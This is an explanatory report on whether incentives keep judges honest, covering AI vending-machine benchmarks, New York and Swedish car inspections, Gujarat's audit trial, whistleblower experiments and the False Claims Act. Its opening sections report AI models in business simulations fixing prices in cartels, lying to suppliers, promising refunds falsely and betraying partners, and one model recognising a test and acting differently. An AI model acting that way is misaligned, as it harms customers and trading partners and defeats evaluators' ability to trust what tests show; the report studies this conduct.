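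Price-fixing is closer to the stream case. The sellers gain, while the buyers never see the emails and may each lose too little to investigate. In February 2026, Futurism described how Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

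However, cheating a rival does not always hurt the public. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then sold its own for $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. The betrayal hurt the rivals but saved customers a cent a drink. The models could write to a "management" address, but they were always told that management might or might not act, and it never intervened.

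The models' conduct varied widely between releases. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 no longer made the false promises of refunds its predecessors had made, and that it fixed prices less often. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

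### Whether misconduct paid

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September's results, an average of $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied, so success in this simulation does not require deception. Opus 5.5, which stopped colluding, made $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. The end of the cartels cannot explain the drop, because these balances come from games in which each model played alone and had no rivals to collude with. Models also differ in many other skills, such as planning and finding cheap suppliers, so a fair test of whether deception raises profit would compare the same model with and without permission to lie. The soda negotiation shows only that a single lie can be profitable.

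Misconduct might be less profitable in real life. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on simulated sales. A real shop that refused most refunds could get a bad reputation and lose customers, and one that fixed prices could be prosecuted.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect that nobody real is involved. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It took customers' complaints for exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model that ignores a complaint because it believes the customer is imaginary might treat a real customer better. Likewise, a model that expects someone to grade its honesty may be more honest than usual.

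Andon Labs has begun to test models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent businesses and run them for real customers. Faisal (2026) describes the first results, which appeared on December 5, 2026, in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen lost money. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Same Day Funeral Programs, a business run by one of the other models, made two sales and lost $503. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages, which ruled out some of the conduct seen in the simulations. The businesses had so few customers that the results show almost nothing about how these models would treat the public if a business depended on them for its profits.

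## Inspectors paid by the people they inspect

Car inspection provides evidence from millions of real customers, which Andon Labs' tests lacked. Federal rules in the United States require many states to test cars' emissions, and most of those states leave the testing to private garages. The driver chooses the garage, pays for the test and wants the car to pass. When a garage passes a car that should fail, the driver avoids a repair bill, while everyone who breathes the exhaust bears a small part of the harm. These people are absent third parties, with no influence over which garage the driver chooses next year.

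### Pass rates where garages compete

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot attract drivers by charging less. They can offer a shorter wait or a cleaner waiting room, but drivers care most about the result.

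To measure competition, Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Almost half the garages had none. They compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year of the test. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass, this is about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The rise associated with the first rival was roughly three times this average. The rise also appeared when they counted rivals within any distance from 0.1 miles to a mile.

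Cars near clusters of garages pass more often, and better condition probably doesn't explain it. The best evidence comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. The test reads faults stored in the car's computer. A mechanic can erase them, but that also resets several of the computer's self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for a while. A car from 1996 to 2000 can pass with two unfinished self-checks, while a newer one is allowed only one, so erasing faults works better on the older cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. There is no obvious reason why only a neighbourhood's pre-2001 cars would be in better condition.

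Rivals also made no difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. A check on 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, is less convincing. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. But Bennett and colleagues' estimates imply that pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby garage, which a lack of competition does not explain. These garages may differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

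Garages were not assigned rivals at random, and Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not prove cause and effect. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) analysed 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests, using a statistical method meant to isolate differences in competition that have nothing to do with the cars. They also found that garages with more competition were more lenient, even though the Swedish market is heavily regulated and its designers had tried to remove the incentive to cheat.

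In New York, the estimate implies about 39,000 extra passes over four years, a small part of the likely total. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests, which are easier to cheat, suggested that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A garage with no rival within two blocks may still have several within a short drive, so counting close neighbours measures only some of the competition. The harm per car can be large, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about 20% of all emissions. If all 39,000 cars were that dirty, they polluted as much as roughly 800,000 average cars.

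### How drivers' choices favour lenient garages

Drivers whose cars failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. About 42% of cars came back overall, so a garage loses a little under five returning drivers for every hundred cars it fails. Most garages also do repairs, which earn far more than testing. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, about half of which is gross profit. If a returning driver had all this work done at the garage, passing a car instead of failing it would be worth about $50 in the next year's profit, which is more than the price of the test. A failure can bring in repair work straight away, but the driver can take the car elsewhere.

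These incentives can make garages more lenient even if nobody sets out to cheat. Suppose one garage routinely clears stored faults after every repair, which can be legitimate, while its neighbour never does. More of the first garage's customers pass, and more of them return. By returning, they reward its leniency, though they may not know why their cars passed and the owner may think they came back for the good service. If the neighbour closes, or copies whatever the busier garage does, the habit spreads.

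The data are consistent with this kind of selection. Among garages with no close rival, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. Closures were common, and 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year. But some garages probably became lenient on purpose. With each additional rival, pass rates rose about four times as much at new garages as at established ones, as one would expect if newcomers used easy tests to win customers. Individual inspectors had little to gain from leniency, since they earned hourly wages and bribes were fairly rare. Bennett and colleagues also cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs take on the pass rate of their new garage.

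### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates because nobody tested the cars a second time. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists did take second measurements. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to send the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

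Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
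- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

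Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two sets of readings for all pollutants, using percentages implied by the trial's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeats | 56% | 62% |
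| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The pattern of false reports is clearest for soot and dust. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, and 7% above it. In repeat readings, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit, so most of the clustering did not come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law demanded. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

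Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. A tendency for more honest auditors to join the new system therefore does not explain the result. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the repeats. The difference was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

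### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice that estimate. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

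The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which made accurate reports a threat mainly to the worst polluters. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure notice or the loss of its electricity in over 70% of cases, while a plant less than 50% over the limit did so in under 10%.

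More frequent measurement may achieve little by itself. In a companion trial in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled the rate of government inspections and assigned the extra visits at random. Plants complied only slightly more. The researchers suspected that the random visits were poorly targeted, since inspectors who choose where to go can concentrate on the plants they think are dirtiest.

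### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues wrote that the sample was too small to test them separately. They also argued that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay but no rechecks, auditors could keep the extra money and report as before. With rechecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work properly if the fee does not cover it.

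The trial offers some evidence on the individual parts of the new system, though none of it comes from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after declining through the first year. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks improved accuracy. Auditors whose readings at a plant under the old system had recently been rechecked became more accurate at other plants under that system, even though their pay there did not depend on accuracy.

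### Whether the improvement lasted or spread

The trial ended after two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by the economists' research network, J-PAL, says the state adopted random assignment and rechecking, which are only part of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that plants pay a fixed price and that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Nobody appears to have published a later comparison of audits with repeat readings, so it is unknown whether Gujarat's auditors are still more accurate.

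In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government officer's, the officer's prevails. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' duties still includes audits assigned by the company behind a project. If companies can use that clause to pick their own auditors, the old conflict of interest could return.

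The old arrangement is still common elsewhere. Companies that sell carbon offsets, credits for reducing or absorbing greenhouse gases, choose and pay the auditors who check their projects. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study in which the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Some 64% of the auditors still active with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary offsets, had approved at least one of these projects. Failures were therefore widespread among auditors, but the figure doesn't measure how often a typical audit fails, because an auditor who checks hundreds of projects has many chances to approve a bad one. Coglianese and Giles attribute the failures partly to "unconscious bias" in the client's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's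 *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

### How far the comparison with AI raters goes

A company that competes for chatbot users is much like a New York garage, because it sees which users return but not whom its answers harmed. Paid annotators are closer to Gujarat's auditors, because the developer whose product they judge hires, instructs and can replace them. In both cases, the party that gains from a favourable judgment helps decide whose judgment is used.

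These remedies are harder to apply to AI ratings. Random assignment and central payment worked on auditors whose income depended on pleasing the plant. The homeowner with the paint thinner gains from the advice itself, no matter who requests or pays for the rating.

Rechecking a rating also differs from rechecking an audit. Gujarat's auditors reported a physical quantity, and a college could sample the same outlet ten days later. A rating reports a preference that other homeowners would probably share, so a recheck would expose the harm only if it measured the stream. Pollution can be measured this way, but a quarrel between sisters has no legal limit and no instrument to measure it, and the nearest substitute may be the other sister's account. Even in Gujarat, the researchers got independent readings by paying technicians to visit the plants, not by rewarding residents for reporting what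 they saw.

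## Experiments on paying people to report harm

Taking independent measurements costs money, and some harms leave nothing to measure. Often the only people who know about a harm are insiders, such as employees, and many of them gain from it. Economists have tested in experiments whether insiders will report what they know and whether payment makes them more willing. An insider who profits from misconduct is in much the same position as an interested rater, since both judge conduct that benefits them at someone else's expense.

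### Insiders who profit from misconduct

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) put 505 participants at a German university into groups of five. Everyone started with 100 points, worth €5. One member of each group, A, could keep this division or switch to one that gave A and B 120 points each, cut C to 60, and left D and E at 100. The instructions avoided words like "misconduct". Most A players still declined to switch, and those who did risked punishment.

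B, C and D learned what A had chosen, but E did not. Each of the three decided in advance whether to tell E if A switched, and the computer carried out the decision of one of them, picked at random. A report cost the informant 6 points (€0.30) and let E take away as many of A's points as E liked. Nobody received those points, so a report did not compensate C for the loss. It also did not reduce B's gain.

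Player B is most like a rater who benefits from harm to someone else. The switch gives B an extra €1 and costs C €2. B can report it for 30 cents and still keep the extra €1, but only 2 of the 17 B players were willing to report, compared with 12 of the 17 C players and 3 of the 17 D players, who neither gained nor lost.

Other groups played the same game with a reward for reporting, a fine for staying silent, or a line in the instructions saying that B, C and D were obliged to tell E. The table shows the share willing to report.

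| Version | Gained (B) | Unaffected (D) | Lost (C) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Plain command | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of €0.50 | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of €2.50 | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of €0.50 | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of €2.50 | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages for each type of player come from only 15 to 18 people, so small differences mean little. Without incentives, insiders who gained were about as silent as those who were unaffected. The difference was clearer when the payment was small. When offered a 50-cent reward, which left an informant 20 cents ahead after the fee, 14 of 16 unaffected insiders reported, but only 7 of 16 who had gained did. Gratitude may be one reason, since B had the extra euro because of A.

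The fines had the strongest effect, especially on insiders who had gained. The 50-cent fine and the 50-cent reward each made reporting 20 cents better than silence, but 13 of 15 profiting insiders reported under the fine, compared with 7 of 16 under the reward. Schmolke and Utikal suggest that people may mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. They also point out that silence was a gamble under the fine, because a silent player was fined only if the computer picked them.

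The plain command involved no money, yet it raised reporting among profiting insiders from 2 of 17 to 8 of 17, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). Nobody could see who had obeyed, so fear for one's reputation does not explain the increase.

In a second experiment, 364 people played in groups of seven without incentives. This time the switch made the group as a whole €1 poorer, whereas before it had only moved money between people. This did not make people more willing to report. Between 12% and 19% of the profiting insiders reported, much as before. Those who had lost money reported 76% of the time if the person receiving the report had also lost money, and a little over 40% of the time otherwise. People's own losses, and to some extent the prospect of a severe punishment, influenced their reporting more than the total harm did.

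The high reporting rate among those who lost may not carry over to diffuse harm. C lost nearly seven times what a report cost, but in the paint thinner example, each person's loss along the stream is only a quarter as large as the effort of complaining. Schmolke and Utikal make an exception for harms too small to prompt the victim to act.

### Why fines are hard to use

Fines had a stronger effect than rewards in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, where the computer could identify who had stayed silent. Outside the laboratory, an authority that needs informants usually doesn't know who they are, so it can seldom fine them. A reward gives unknown witnesses a reason to come forward, so Schmolke and Utikal favour rewards in practice.

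How well fines work may also depend on what people think others do. In another laboratory experiment, *The Effect of Incentive Framing and Descriptive Norms on Internal Whistleblowing* (2017), penalties had a bigger advantage over rewards when there were stronger signs that people usually report. Fines might therefore work less well than these results suggest in a company where everyone keeps quiet.

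### Employees whose manager breaks the law

In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), the harm fell on people outside the firm, whereas the victim in Schmolke and Utikal's game was another insider. The 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played either members of the public or members of a firm with one manager and two employees. Firm members first solved puzzles together for shared earnings, to build some loyalty among them.

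The employees then earned money for a common fund by doing sums. Half of the fund went to the manager and a quarter to each employee. The manager could double the fund by solving at least eight of 12 harder problems, or by breaking the law. Breaking the law took $1 from each of six members of the public and could raise each employee's pay by up to $3. An employee could pay $2.50 to report this, and the manager then lost $7, but the public got nothing back. In half of the versions, the employee who reported also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

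Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public could send the informant a smiling, neutral or frowning face. In some versions the public knew that law-breaking cost them money, while in others they knew only that a manager might break the law. The table shows the share of employees willing to report, with 20 to 34 employees in each version.

| | No reward, no faces | Reward only | Faces only | Reward and faces |
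|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards sharply increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond, the reward made no difference.

The effect of public judgment depended on whether the public knew it had been harmed. Averaged over the versions with and without rewards, the prospect of being judged lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public was unaware of its loss, and raised it by about as much when the public was aware. The rise came entirely from the versions with a reward, where reporting went from 21% to 57%. Without a reward, judgment did not increase reporting by employees even when the public knew of the harm.

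Across all versions, 63% of the public sent a smiling face and only 4% a frowning one, although employees seem to have expected an uninformed public to see them as snitches. People who did not know about their loss were more likely to send a smiling face than people who did, perhaps because those who knew were annoyed about the money and blamed everyone in the firm. The public also did not think less of informants who had been paid.

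Loyalty mattered too. Employees who owed more of their earlier earnings to their teammates were less likely to report the manager.

Neither laboratory experiment shows clearly whether paying informants prevents misconduct. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, fewer managers seemed to break the law when informants could earn a reward, but only 8% of the 103 managers broke it at all, too few to compare the versions reliably. In Schmolke and Utikal's game the difference went the other way, with 6 of 18 A players switching when informants could earn €2.50, compared with 1 of 17 when there was no incentive to report.

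### Paying teachers to report absent colleagues

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) studied the question in real workplaces. Working with Afghanistan's Ministry of Education, he had surveyors phone 2,040 employees, most of them teachers, at 151 schools in 2018. Each employee heard the names of ten colleagues and said whether each colleague had been at work every day the previous week. Seven of the ten had been absent during an unannounced inspection some months earlier.

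The surveyors then randomly varied what they told employees. They offered some 100 afghanis (about $1.30, or two hours' pay) for each colleague reported absent, and offered others nothing. They also promised some that the names would stay with the researchers, and told others that the names might go to the ministry, which could cut a colleague's pay or dismiss them. No names went to the ministry, and the surveyors said so at the end of every call. The table shows the share of employees who reported at least one colleague.

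| | No payment | Payment for each name |
|---|---|---|
| Names stay with the researchers | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Names may go to the ministry | 15.2% | 10.5% |

Without payment, employees were more than twice as likely to report a colleague's absence when the report could lead to punishment as when it could not. They evidently wanted something done about absence. Payment nearly doubled reporting when reports had no consequences, but cut it by about a third when a colleague might be punished. Both changes are statistically significant.

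The sum was the same in both cases, so its size alone cannot explain why payment backfired. Fear does not explain it either, since paid employees were not noticeably more worried about consequences for themselves. Fiorin argues that people dislike being paid to harm a colleague. In a later survey, 58% of those who answered thought it was right to report absence, but only 31% thought so if the report earned a reward. Many refused to answer, and everyone heard the question about unpaid reporting first, which may have widened the gap.

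A comparison between schools supports this explanation. Where most of the staff disapproved of paid reporting, payment cut the share who reported to the ministry from 16.3% to 7.4%. In the other schools it made no real difference (15.2% without payment, 15.9% with it). Payment discouraged reporting whether the example of punishment people heard was a pay cut or a dismissal, so the severity of the threatened punishment did not seem to matter.

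Unlike interested raters, these employees did not gain from the misconduct. When a teacher is absent, pupils lose lessons and colleagues have to watch an extra class. The results therefore show how payment affects people who dislike the misconduct but know the person responsible, and leave open whether it would persuade someone who gains from the misconduct to report it.

### How payment can weaken a moral motive

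Economists say that payment *crowds out* a moral motive when it weakens the reasons people had for doing something unpaid. Butler and colleagues give a simple model in which an employee weighs money, morality and public approval. Subtracting the value of silence from the value of reporting gives

advantage of reporting = Δx + 2m(2p − 1) + 2s(2q − 1)

Here Δx is the money the employee gains or loses by reporting, p is the employee's estimate of the probability that reporting is right, and q is their estimate of the probability that the public will approve. The weights m and s measure how much the employee cares about doing the right thing and about public approval. If the public has no way to respond, q is set to one half and the last term disappears.

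Suppose that nobody will pass judgment, reporting costs 5, m is 10 and p is 0.7. The moral term is then 8, which exceeds the cost by 3, so the employee reports. A reward of 10 would turn the cost of 5 into a net gain of 5. But if taking money makes the employee doubt that reporting is right, and p drops to 0.3, the moral term becomes −8 and the employee stays silent. With p at 0.3, the employee would report only if the reward were more than 13.

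The model shows how a payment can work in one setting and backfire in another. In the Afghan schools, when a report harmed nobody, there was little for the payment to undermine. Fiorin cannot fully separate a dislike of being paid for harm from a weakened sense of civic duty, but thinks the survey answers point more to the dislike. Butler and colleagues found no sign that rewards made employees care less about public approval. They suggest that some crowding out may explain their one exception, in which a reward had no effect even though the public knew of its own loss, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

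### Why the results differ

The size of the payment matters, but other factors must matter too. A net gain of 20 cents more than doubled reporting in Schmolke and Utikal's game, while two hours' pay reduced it in Fiorin's experiment in Afghanistan. Fiorin acknowledges that a much larger sum might have increased reporting there, and successful whistleblowers in American fraud cases can receive thousands or millions of dollars.

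Offering a reward can also discourage people from reporting harms that don't qualify for it. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment in which Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg gave scenarios to 166 graduate accounting students. The students thought that people were more likely to report a fraud if they would be paid. But if the fraud was too small to qualify, the students thought people were less likely to report it than if there were no reward at all. In ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Incentives Can Discourage Whistleblowing* (2017), Wainberg explains that talk of money makes people weigh costs and benefits when they would otherwise have asked what was right. Some real programmes have such a threshold, including that of the US securities regulator, which pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Rewarding reports of large harms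 could therefore make people less likely to report small ones.

Whether people can see the harm matters mainly because it affects what informants expect others to think of them. Employees in Santa Barbara could hope for thanks from people who knew they had lost money. Someone who reports a harm that nobody has noticed may expect to look merely disloyal. This is less of a problem for pollution that people can see.

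The relationship between informant and wrongdoer probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Schmolke and Utikal's participants reported a stranger at another computer terminal, who lost a few euros at most. Butler and colleagues' employees had a little shared history with their manager. Fiorin's teachers, who often worked in small, close communities, had to name a colleague who might lose their job. Fiorin (2022) lists several other differences, including culture and the timing of the decision, which the laboratory participants made before any misconduct had happened. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

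### Rewards that go to charity

If people dislike profiting from a colleague's punishment, one remedy is to give the money to someone else. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with "prosocial" rewards, such as donations to charity, which benefit someone other than the informant. They studied reports made within a company by employees who were unsure whether misconduct had happened or how much harm it had done. Prosocial rewards made reporting more likely than no reward did, and they were no less effective than cash.

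Kelly and colleagues also found weak evidence that prosocial rewards work partly by making a report seem more moral. Cash had no such effect. This fits the idea that a donation avoids some of the crowding out. It is unclear whether a donation would have raised reporting in the Afghan schools, where cash reduced it.

Critics also worry that if only outside authorities pay, employees will stop raising problems within the company, where someone could fix them sooner. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, considers this criticism unjustified for environmental offences. He asked people in a survey how much money would lead them to report to an authority, and how much would deter them from reporting internally first. People who cared more about others were more willing to report by either route.

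### From small stakes to real risks

Reporting rates of 80% or 90% in a laboratory are a poor predictor of reporting in a workplace. The laboratory rewards were worth no more than €2.50 or $5, and the participants were students whom nobody could punish for speaking up, whereas real informants may lose their jobs or their friends. Although Fiorin's surveyors promised confidentiality, three quarters of the employees expected problems if they reported someone, and these employees were about 8 percentage points less likely to report. In *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, money increased people's trust in their organisation, and with it their intention to report, when the threat of retaliation was low, but it had no significant effect on trust when the threat was high.

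People who rate a chatbot seldom have to fear retaliation, so in this respect laboratory experiments are a better guide to raters than to employees. The experiments are a worse guide to raters in another respect, because Schmolke and Utikal's B players could report harm without giving up their gain. A rater who benefits from a convenient answer but marks it down is asking for less of something they want, although one rating among millions will hardly change what they get.

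The laboratory participants also knew who had lost and how much. A homeowner who doesn't know where the storm drain leads cannot report the harm, and a reward might only encourage guessing. Neither laboratory experiment measured this risk for reports of misconduct, because the computer passed on only what had really happened. In Afghanistan, employees could lie, and the payment did not depend on whether they told the truth. Fiorin compared their answers with inspections, payroll records and other colleagues' reports. Employees who were absent during unannounced inspections were three times as likely to be named as those who were present, and payment did not measurably reduce accuracy. But even in the group that reported most, employees named only 2.7% of the colleagues on their lists, so the comparison could have missed a modest rise in false reports.

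## Whistleblower suits over fraud against the government

American whistleblowers can receive large rewards under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. Congress passed the Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army during the Civil War, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or knowingly avoids paying money they owe the government.

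More than half of the suits concern health care. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to choose the billing codes it sends to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65 and people with disabilities. If the system picks codes that overcharge Medicare, the hospital gains, and its managers may rate the system highly. The taxpayers who cover the bill are absent third parties, and none of them will notice the loss. But an employee who finds out that the managers knew about the overcharging can sue on the government's behalf.

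### From a sealed complaint to a settlement

According to Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, the relator in such a qui tam suit files a complaint with a federal court *under seal*, meaning the court tells the government about it but not the public or the company. The court can dismiss the case if the relator talks about it in public.

The Justice Department then investigates with the agency that lost the money. It has 60 days but can ask for extensions of six months at a time, and most cases stay sealed for about two years. The secrecy lets investigators collect evidence before the company knows about the suit, though the company may guess when it receives a demand for its records.

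Next the department decides whether to *intervene*, which means joining the suit and taking control of it. If it declines, the relator can pursue the suit alone. The court then lifts the seal, and the company must answer the complaint. Few cases go to trial, because trials are expensive. Companies usually settle when the evidence is clear, and relators often drop suits that are going badly.

A company that loses the suit can owe up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined the suit, and 25% to 30% if it did not. In Dey and colleagues' data, successful whistleblowers were paid an average of four years after filing.

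Only the first person to sue over a particular fraud can claim the reward. Nobody can base a suit on information that is already public, unless they were its original source. These rules reserve the money for people who tell the government something new.

### How one person gets a reason to act

Leder-Luis (2023) found in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* that half of the successful healthcare suits settled for $1.5 million or less. Spread over 150 million taxpayers, $1.5 million is one cent each. The median whistleblower in these suits received about $250,000.

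The Act avoids the problem Olson described. If one of the 200 people along the stream could sue for everyone's combined loss of 10 and keep a fifth, that person would receive 2, ten times the effort of complaining. A relator does not need to be one of the victims.

Leder-Luis expresses the decision to sue as an inequality. With p for the chance of winning, the relator and their lawyer go ahead if

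p × s × R > C

where s is the relator's share, R is the amount the government would recover, and C is what the suit costs them, including the damage to the relator's career. Suppose a hospital has overcharged Medicare by $1 million and would have to pay three times that. With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% share, the expected reward is $180,000, which may well interest a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings. If the hospital had overcharged by $50,000, the expected reward would be $9,000, and probably nobody would sue. The loss to each taxpayer can be tiny, but the total has to be large.

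The reward depends on what the government has already lost, not on the losses a suit prevents. A fraud that takes a small sum every year for decades may be well worth stopping, but someone who reports it early earns little. Waiting would increase the damages and therefore the reward, though another relator might file first.

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,297 qui tam suits filed in the year that ended in September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 the year before. The government opened another 401 matters on its own initiative. Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion, the most in any year, and about $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Because cases take years, most of this money probably came from suits filed in earlier years.

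Some of the money may never be paid, because companies have appealed some judgments. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) describes an appeal against a jury award of $1.64 billion in one qui tam case. An appeals court heard arguments in March 2026, and the case has since gone to mediation. If the department's record total includes this award, the award makes up nearly a quarter of it.

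### Estimating the fraud that did not happen

Recoveries come from past fraud. The suits may bring a larger benefit through *deterrence*, which means that would-be offenders hold back because they expect to be caught. Nobody can observe deterrence directly, so Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if certain suits had never been filed.

The study covers four groups of successful suits, which were the largest that Leder-Luis could trace in Medicare's records. The most important group concerns "outlier" payments. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis and adds an outlier payment for unusually expensive patients. In November 2002 a relator sued Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, for allegedly manipulating its cost reports to collect more of these payments. Tenet later settled for $788 million without admitting guilt. Outlier payments to all hospitals had been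 about $500 million a month and fell by more than half after the suit.

Leder-Luis estimated how much of the fall was due to the suits by using a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other kinds of spending chosen to match the rise in the suspect spending before the first suit. Fraudulent spending often grows unusually fast, so little else may be growing at the same rate at the same time. Leder-Luis therefore allowed the comparison series to shift in time, so that it could match a similar rise from a few years earlier or later.

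The estimated saving is the gap between the mix and actual spending after the suit. Leder-Luis added up five years of savings, gave less weight to later years, and subtracted any extra spending on substitute treatments. The table shows the results. Its last two columns and final row were calculated from the study's figures.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving | Saving per $1 of settlement | Share of total saving |
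|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated outlier payments | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.92 | 92% |
| Botox promoted for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$0.04 billion | −$0.07 | 0% |
| Needless hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $0.28 billion | $1.31 | 1% |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.09 | 6% |
| All four groups | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.91 | 100% |
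| Without outlier payments | $0.99 billion | $1.46 billion | $1.48 | 8% |

The headline saving is $18.9 billion from $1.9 billion in settlements, but nearly all of it comes from outlier payments. The other three groups account for about $1.5 billion in savings from about $1 billion in settlements.

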